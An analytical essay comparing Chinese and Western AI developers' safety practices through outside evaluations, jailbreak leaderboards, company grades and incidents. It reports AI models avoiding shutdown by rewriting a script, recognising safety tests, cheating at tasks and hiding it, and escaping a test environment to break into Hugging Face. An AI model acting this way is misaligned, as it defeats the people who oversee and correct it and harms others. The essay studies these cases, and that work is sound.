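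Some Western companies have also let outsiders study models that the public can't use. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. The main finding, as summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without humans knowing. All four companies are American, and no comparable information is public about what agents could do inside Alibaba or ByteDance.

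### DeepSeek's outside assessment

A more detailed Chinese disclosure appeared after SemiAnalysis had finished its count. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance to test one of its models, and Concordia AI published the results on November 26 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings, so Concordia AI had more freedom than METR did when it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. But Concordia AI could only send prompts to the model and read its answers. If "0813" in the model's name refers to an August 13 launch, the results came out about three and a half months later.

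Concordia AI found the model less dangerous than the leading closed and open-weight models in all five areas it tested: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human baselines on some biology tests, including ones on laboratory troubleshooting.

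When Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defenses, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Additional guardrails around the model improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. As with R1, people who download the model don't get those guardrails.

The guardrails also reduced loss-of-control behavior. In tests where the model could avoid shutdown by rewriting a script, it did so in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI warned that the model often recognized this kind of test. The rate in ordinary use could be higher if the model behaved better because it suspected it was being observed, or lower if it treated the shutdown as a puzzle with nothing at stake.

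With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study. The only Western model in the comparison was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the assessment is good evidence about DeepSeek but little evidence of how Chinese developers compare with Western ones other than OpenAI.

### Resistance to misuse

FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit in California, measures safeguards by what it costs to defeat them. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is a sensible measure because a safeguard that takes $50,000 to break is imperfect but still stops an attacker who has $500.

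For Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, the main lesson of FAR.AI's work was that every model should have the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Four models are too few for a comparison between countries.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, measures how likely an attack is to succeed on a single attempt. Its results for chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models. On the chemical test, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts that chance at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try more than once. If every attempt were independent, 50 attempts would have a 51 percent chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at least once and a 95 percent chance with Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company that monitors its service may ban the attacker well before the 50th attempt.

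An older test by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, shows how much Chinese models can differ from one another. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports how often each model gave a safe response and how often it resisted prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | Over 99% | 100% |
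| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | Over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |

The five Chinese models resisted 69 percent of jailbreaks on average, and the two Western ones resisted 98.5 percent. But the model from MiniMax, a start-up, matched Anthropic's, and Alibaba's two models were 52 percentage points apart. The Western average covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether Meta or xAI would have done better than Moonshot.

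Concordia AI's risk monitor covers more developers. Its risk index reflects both how capable a model is in a dangerous field and how safely it behaves. In the monitor's first results, from late 2025, only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 in a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak. Results for the other Western and Chinese developers were mixed. Loss-of-control risk had risen sharply for xAI's Grok, as had biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan, while several risks had fallen for DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax after early peaks.

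By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold. A model's index rises if the model becomes more capable and its safeguards stay the same, so a higher index doesn't necessarily mean that developers have become more careless.

### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan also tests how often AI agents cheat at ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with whatever scores its work, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams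 shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of the 20 models, at 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1 percent, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among the worst. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed American models, did even worse, cheating in 50.9 percent and 62.8 percent of runs.

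Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, Western models have no clear advantage on this test. Gemini 4 Neon did much better than the Z.ai and Moonshot models, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. Google's two models are nearly 55 points apart, so a buyer would learn more from knowing the model than from knowing its developer or the developer's country.

The low scores also depend on the tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Gray Swan tested newer models on more ordinary work, which could explain much of the difference.

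Cheating may also be a sign that a model will later misbehave in more serious ways. InternetUA cites research Anthropic published in August that found this pattern in models that learned to cheat during training.

### Company grades

The Future of Life Institute graded whole companies in July 2026. Seven outside experts assessed them on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. Scores use the American college scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. One of the areas, "current harms", covers safety benchmark results, privacy, watermarking, real-world incidents and military use.

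| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- |

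The French company Mistral, which belongs to neither group, came last with 0.33.

These criteria favor companies that publish, so a company that tested its models strictly but told nobody would score badly. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks, and ten concern information sharing. None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework, though such documents were becoming common elsewhere. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

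One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Z.ai did, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The survey covered practices that companies seldom describe in public, such as whistleblower protection, so not answering probably lowered the four companies' scores on other indicators too.

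The Future of Life Institute thinks the three Chinese companies' grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It credits Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and building some safety research into its products, but describes deferring entirely to the government as "complete passivity" toward the largest risks. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk. This stance might explain why even the best company got only a C+, but it would not obviously favor American companies over Chinese ones.

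The grades also predate the precautions that Z.ai and Moonshot took with their models later in 2026, as well as ByteDance's new safety department. Moonshot and ByteDance weren't graded.

### Western companies without OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the American lead in these grades. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average drops to 1.33 and the gap to 0.59.

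The letter grades allow only approximate averages for the six areas, because a letter is less exact than a score.

| Area | Five US companies | US without OpenAI and Anthropic | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 0.90 | 1.37 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Governance | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
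| Information sharing | 2.20 | 1.67 | 0.90 |

Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies (Google, Meta and xAI) still have a large lead in risk assessment and safety frameworks. But the Chinese companies do better on current harms, the area that depends most on how released models behave. This suggests that much of the three American companies' lead comes from what they assess and write down. It does not prove that Chinese models are safer than theirs, since the reviewers may have marked American companies down for military work or for their handling of incidents.

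Removing the two best companies from only one group is somewhat unfair, because doing so would lower any group's average. If Z.ai, the highest-scoring Chinese company, is also removed, the Chinese average falls to 0.67 and the American lead is 0.66 points. That is still more than a third smaller than the lead before any companies were removed.

The three remaining American companies scored very differently from one another. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, more than twice as high as any Chinese company, while xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. A customer who knew only that a model came from one of these three would have little idea how carefully it had been tested.

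Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic helps check whether good practice is common among Western developers, but it would give a poor estimate of the risk that Western models pose, because those two companies make some of the most capable and widely used models. For misuse, the weakest safeguards may matter more than the average, because an attacker can choose which model to use, and careful work at Anthropic does nothing to stop someone who has downloaded a less protected one. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects that if a major misuse incident happens fairly soon, it will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards.

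### Incidents

The most serious publicly known loss-of-control incident happened at OpenAI, the company with the best score on Gray Swan's cheating test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face. InternetUA describes this as an attempt to find the test answers. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

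Either way, it was the same kind of cheating that Gray Swan measures, on a far larger scale. OpenAI may have improved its training before it released GPT-6.2 Astra four months later. But a very low rate of cheating in 25 scenarios does little to rule out rare incidents when a company runs huge numbers of agents.

Anthropic had problems similar to OpenAI's. In June, it disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SC Media, and this contributed to the higher risk rating in August.

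No Chinese developer has publicly reported a comparable incident, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Companies that publish few test results are unlikely to disclose accidents voluntarily, and METR has not examined what agents do inside Chinese companies. The break-in at Hugging Face also had an outside victim, which made it much harder to keep quiet than an incident confined to a developer's own machines.

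The number of incidents also depends on how many agents a company runs and how capable they are. A developer that runs ten times as many agents as an equally careful one should expect about ten times as many incidents. Nobody has published the figures needed to turn these incidents into rates. Until someone does, the Western incidents are good evidence that strong safety teams and detailed reports don't prevent serious failures, but they can't show whether Chinese or Western developers fail more often.

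### Test recognition and the age of models

Models' ability to recognize when they are being tested has not affected Chinese and American scores equally. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing a test to doing so nearly as often as American models, according to research by Neo Research described in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could also tell when researchers were testing it.

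This casts some doubt on earlier comparisons. The Fudan group found that models tend to give safer answers when they recognize a test. If American models recognized tests more often than Chinese ones in 2025, that year's tests would have exaggerated the Western lead. Chinese models could then seem to be catching up on safety partly because they had come to recognize tests more often by mid-2026. Neither effect is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between Claude and Kimi K2 in Holistic AI's test.

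Comparisons can also mislead when the models differ in age or ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on capability but far behind on safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

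Opus 4.6 is therefore a better comparison for Z.ai's safety practice than Anthropic's newest model. In June, Z.ai needed safeguards for roughly the same level of hacking ability as Anthropic had in February. If GLM-5.2's protections were weaker than those of Opus 4.6 at its launch, Z.ai was less careful at the same level of danger. If they were weaker only than those on later Claude models, some of the gap arose because Anthropic had reached that level earlier. The reason for weak safeguards doesn't change the risk of an attack today.

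Safety practices can also change faster than the rankings. Concordia AI found the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the F it gave DeepSeek does not reflect the improvement.

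## Whether the division of research explains the difference

OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models better than most other developers do, and they also do a lot of their own safety research. Chinese companies lag in protecting their models, and professors do most of the safety research in China. Three arguments, each with some force, suggest that where research happens affects what developers do with it. But China and the West differ in several other ways that could produce the same gap.

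### Research inside the developer

The argument for doing research inside a developer has four premises:

1. A finding changes practice only when someone who controls a model's training or release acts on it.
2. A developer's own researchers can study unreleased models, try a fix at full size and argue for it with the people who decide.
3. Developers therefore adopt more of their own researchers' findings than of outsiders' findings.
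4. Western developers do more of this research themselves than Chinese developers do.

If all four hold, Western developers should have better safety practices. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which went from paper to product in four months, fit the argument well.

Employees mostly study problems their employer already wants to solve, which raises the share of their work that it adopts. Nobody has published the real figures, but suppose a company's researchers work on ten problems, all of which matter to the company, and it adopts eight of their fixes. Outsiders work on 100 problems, 20 of which matter to the company, and it adopts fixes for ten of those 20. The company has adopted 80 percent of the inside work and 10 percent of the outside work. Counting only the problems that matter to it, the figures are 80 and 50 percent, so in this example more than half of the insiders' apparent advantage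 comes from their choice of topic.

Access still helps in this example, since 80 percent is more than 50. Insiders can also change a company's goals. The staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who doubt that the strongest internal models are safe to release can press their executives in a way no professor can.

The fourth premise is less certain than it looks, because it rests on published work. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with competition with China, cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If other Chinese companies do the same, they do more research of their own than their publications show.

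### Research outside the developer

The argument for outside research is based on incentives. A company gains from favorable test results and can keep unfavorable ones private. Researchers with no stake in the product have less reason to seek favorable results or withhold unfavorable ones, so the public can trust their findings more. They can also study subjects with no commercial payoff, such as how chatbots affect people after release. A country with many outside researchers should therefore find more of the problems that companies miss or would rather not discuss.

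Outside researchers seldom have both independence and access to a company's models. The Fudan group was free to contradict OpenAI but could not examine its models, while METR had much more access and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Universities have also neglected most of the subjects that companies neglect. Even a trustworthy result can make models safer only if developers use it.

Better contracts can ease the conflict between independence and access. DeepSeek gave Concordia AI no access to the inside of its model, but it also gave up any right to veto the findings. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Companies may also notice outside research more readily than academics fear,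 though they may not adopt it. One large Chinese technology company told Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, that it has an AI agent survey the American safety debate and report on it every day.

An outside tester may also have its own interests. Shanghai AI Laboratory is separate from Alibaba but builds competing models. In Asia Society's account of the World AI Conference, Paul Triolo points out that the laboratory is a developer, a state-supported institute, a commercial operation and a potential judge of its rivals. He found little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand access to other companies' models before release. Its results are more independent than Alibaba's own, but less independent than those of a tester with no commercial interest.

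### Standards that bind every company

Voluntary adoption, inside or outside the developer, reaches only companies that are willing. The argument for state standards tries to fix this:

1. Some companies will take few precautions if the choice is theirs.
2. A mandatory standard applies to every company in the market, whatever its managers think of the risk.
3. In China, safety researchers help to write the standards.
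4. A finding can therefore reach companies that would have ignored the paper.

Researchers may help write the standards, but officials decide which risks to include. China Media Project objects that the official "AI safety" standards of March 2025 serve the Party's control of information. If a system can spread a precaution to every company, officials can use it to spread censorship just as efficiently.

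Standards can also weaken before they reach developers. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe how the CAC's April 2023 draft rules would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output. Scholars published criticisms, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were softer. Some earlier Chinese rules were too vague to enforce, including one requiring platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". Singer and Sheehan also find that China's leaders tighten the rules when they feel technologically strong and loosen them when the country seems to be falling behind.

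The 2023 episode weakens the argument less than it first appears to, because the experts removed a requirement that no developer could have met. The earlier rules also had some effect, since platforms added a way to turn off algorithmic recommendations. According to Labenz, Chinese companies with chatbots ready in 2023 had to wait about six months to launch them while officials wrote the standards. The state can make unwilling companies stop, but so far it has used that power mainly to control content. The argument depends on the state also using it to reduce risks from weapons or loss of control.

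### Differences between companies in one country

Comparing companies within a country is a better test than comparing countries. American developers draw on the same universities and nonprofits, hire from the same pool, and operate under roughly the same laws. If the national division of research determined how careful a company is, these developers should be similarly careful.

The American companies' scores vary widely in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second, Meta was well behind, and xAI scored below two Chinese companies. The difference between the American and Chinese averages accounts for about 43 percent of the variation in the eight companies' scores. Another 54 percent is variation among the five American companies, and the rest is variation among the three Chinese ones.

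The previous edition showed a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found a substantial gap between the top three companies and a next tier that included both American companies (xAI and Meta) and Chinese ones (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba). Axios reports that over the following seven months, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. American universities and nonprofits can hardly have changed enough in that time to explain either move.

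eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that these grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use, because they also cover governance and transparency. But tests of behavior give similar results. On Gray Swan's cheating test, the best and worst of the 20 models both came from American companies.

Supporters of in-house safety research could fairly reply that we should compare companies rather than countries, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish a lot of frontier safety research, are also more careful than xAI, which publishes little. Google DeepMind is harder to explain this way. It helped invent training on human feedback and has a large safety staff, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any other model in the test. Its newer Gemini 4 Neon did far better, so perhaps the research reaches some of Google's products before others. Even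 so, employing safety researchers does not guarantee that a particular model benefits from their work.

Within China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the companies also differ in their attitudes to safety. The laboratory both trains models and studies their safety, as Anthropic does. Triolo credits it with expertise that only comes from building models, and says it treats safety as an engineering problem to test throughout a model's development. In the same Asia Society account, Alvin Wang Graylin says commercial developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Both work under the same government and compete for the same scarce chips, so something else must explain their different attitudes.

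It is harder to tell whether the laboratory's models are safer, because its risk report left out its own InternLM series and the Future of Life Institute did not grade the laboratory. The laboratory also has public funding and fewer customers to lose, which would make it easier to be careful even if the research made no difference. A useful test would run the same attacks on an InternLM model and a Qwen model of the same age and ability.

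Chinese companies' safety practices have also changed faster than the division of research. Besides Tencent's system card, Thorbecke lists Moonshot's reduction of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill, Z.ai's staged release, DeepSeek's outside assessment and new guardrails on Alibaba's flagship model. These changes all came within a few months, while universities remained the main source of Chinese safety research. Because the division of research stayed much the same, it can't by itself explain such a sudden change, although years of university work may have made the change easier.

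Thorbecke attributes the change to the debate abroad and to growing pressure at home, where officials recently announced plans for legislation covering AI's whole life cycle. Thorbecke also thinks self-interest may achieve more than an agreement between governments, since Beijing has no reason to tolerate machines that threaten the Party's hold on power. This is a columnist's reading of a few recent cases, several of which are announcements whose effects nobody has measured. Still, the explanation fits the timing better than any based on where researchers work.

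### Following behind the frontier

Labenz reports an explanation that does not depend on research. Chinese models trail the best American ones by about nine months. Their developers, especially the start-ups, can see that models of similar ability have been on sale for a while without a disaster, and conclude that they can release their own without much worry. Labenz thinks Meta reasoned the same way when it gave away Llama 2 and Llama 3, and that this reasoning has so far proved right.

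This explanation fits differences within countries, since Meta was also a follower and took fewer precautions than the leaders. It also fits changes over time, since Z.ai delayed releasing its model weights and Moonshot filtered its training data when their models were becoming good enough at hacking to be a serious danger in their own right.

The reasoning is a much poorer justification for weak safeguards. If a disaster had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 92 percent chance of nine months without one. The leaders' models also had monitoring, refusals and account bans, which may be why no disaster happened in those nine months. Their record may not apply to a follower that copies the ability without the protections.

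### Computing power and money

Several people in the Chinese industry told Graylin that American export controls make AI less safe, because developers short of chips have less computing power for testing. Practitioners described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading ones, and engineers lose time adapting models to them. The people who make this argument have an interest in it, since they would like Washington to lift the controls. But the argument is plausible, because a company that can barely train its next model will be reluctant to set aside chips for adversarial testing of the current one.

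A lack of money is a weaker excuse, at least for the best-known companies. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October with Tencent's backing. That money could pay for safety researchers and outside testers, even though it can't buy chips that American companies aren't allowed to sell.

Richer companies aren't consistently more careful than others in the same country, either. xAI has some of the largest computing clusters in the world and got an F, while MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, made a model that matched Anthropic's in resisting jailbreaks. Some safeguards also need little computing to run. Anthropic's latest classifiers probably add less than 1 percent to the cost of running a model, though developing them took far more than that. Limited resources may well explain why Chinese companies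 run fewer large evaluations, but they are a poor explanation for why those companies publish so few results from the tests they do run.

### Open weights

Part of the gap comes from how companies release their models. A downloaded model runs without the filters on its developer's servers, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can also retrain it to get around its built-in safeguards. A test that used downloaded models where available would therefore make two equally careful companies look different if only one of them published its weights.

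Graylin thinks Chinese companies keep their models open, despite this risk, more for commercial reasons than political ones. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and that they saw benefits in Chinese technology being used around the world.

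Officials may also believe they could undo a release. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. Labenz heard something similar. The government can tell cloud companies to stop running a model, and Labenz thinks it could find someone running one illicitly by their electricity use. People also told him that the newest models are too big to run on a laptop; Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

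These points are reassuring mainly inside China. Other governments don't have the same control over their networks, and a criminal group can rent hardware that a lone troublemaker could not afford. Labenz considers this a blind spot in Chinese thinking, and he is probably right.

Open weights can't explain everything else. OpenAI ran adversarial tests on gpt-oss before releasing its weights and published the results, so an open release doesn't prevent testing or disclosure. Grok 4.7 is closed, yet it cheated in about half of its runs. Alibaba now keeps its most powerful model closed, so outsiders could make a cleaner comparison by testing it alongside Alibaba's open models.

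### What the law asks for

Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while Chinese officials debate control against speed. The clearest evidence is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which listed six kinds of AI risk and began with political ones, such as a fake video of a leader that sets off unrest. Economic planners want next-generation devices and AI agents to reach more than 90 percent adoption by 2030. In Lee's account, researchers who study frontier risks have much less authority than the security officials or the planners. Chinese developers worry most about breaking the rules on political content, because that could put them out of business.

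Samm Sacks of the think tank New America argues that China cares about more than protecting the Party. In a November 2026 article for the Financial Times, Sacks agrees that control of information is central, but points to a September report linked to the CAC that covers attacks on power and transport systems and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and recommends evaluations before deployment. Sacks also found Chinese companies anxious about new rules that address self-harm and suicide among users of companion chatbots. Some had removed their agents from app stores rather than risk a violation.

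Lee is closer to the truth about what Chinese law now requires, since the binding rules still contain little about frontier risks. Sacks's example is more useful for predicting what would happen if the law changed. Companies that withdraw a product over a rule on companion chatbots would probably also comply with a rule requiring them to test whether their models help with biological weapons.

Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies do so little beyond what the rules require because they regard setting safety standards as the government's job, and publishing their own might even seem like overstepping. This would explain why Chinese companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit never published them. Labenz offers this as his interpretation, not as something a company told him. He names nobody he met, so readers can't check how many people held this view or what they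 had to gain from it. He paid for the trip himself, but Anthropic, which fares very well in his comparison, sponsors the podcast.

Law better explains the minimum that companies have in common than the differences above it. MiniMax and Moonshot answer to the same regulator, but their models performed very differently against jailbreaks. Anthropic and xAI also differ, though both face the same voluntary American system. The legal explanation is also partly compatible with the argument for standards. If Chinese companies neglect loss of control because no rule mentions it, that is some evidence that a rule would work.

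### Founders' aims

Founders' aims best fit the differences among American companies. The three highest-scoring companies in the index are Anthropic, whose founders set out to build a company around safety, OpenAI, whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and DeepMind, whose founders were worried about the dangers of AI before Google bought the company. Meta and the large Chinese technology companies came to AI from social networks, shopping and search.

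However, a founder's worry about AI is not enough. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years and helped start OpenAI before he founded xAI. Competition can also weaken good intentions. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds.

This explanation poses the biggest problem for the argument that safety research inside a company makes it more cautious. Founders who care about safety hire safety researchers and also insist on more cautious releases, so the research and the caution would appear together even if neither caused the other. In that case, a company whose leaders had no interest in safety could hire 100 safety researchers and change very little.

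### Two countries and about fifteen companies

China and the West differ in at least six ways that might matter, including how they divide research, and comparing only the two can't show which of these explains the gap. Separating their effects would require countries with other combinations, such as one with Chinese-style universities and Western-style law, or one with abundant chips and open weights.

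Companies provide more cases, but only about fifteen (nine leading Chinese developers and about six American ones). The Future of Life Institute graded only eight of them, three of which are Chinese. Three companies picked at random from the eight would score as low as the Chinese three in 3 of the 56 possible draws, or about one in 19. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders, the figure is 3 in 20. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but quite a plausible one for the gap that remains without those two.

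Even fifteen overstates the evidence, because the companies are not independent. They copy published methods, Western companies hire each other's staff, and a scare at one company can change policy at the others. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, gave every developer in either country a new reason to be careful.

Studying a company that reorganizes its research would be more informative than another ranking. ByteDance has a new alignment department, so outsiders could test its models from before and after the change and compare the difference with Baidu's over the same period. If ByteDance improved much more, that would give some support to the argument for in-house research. It wouldn't prove it, since a company that creates such a department may already have decided to be more careful.
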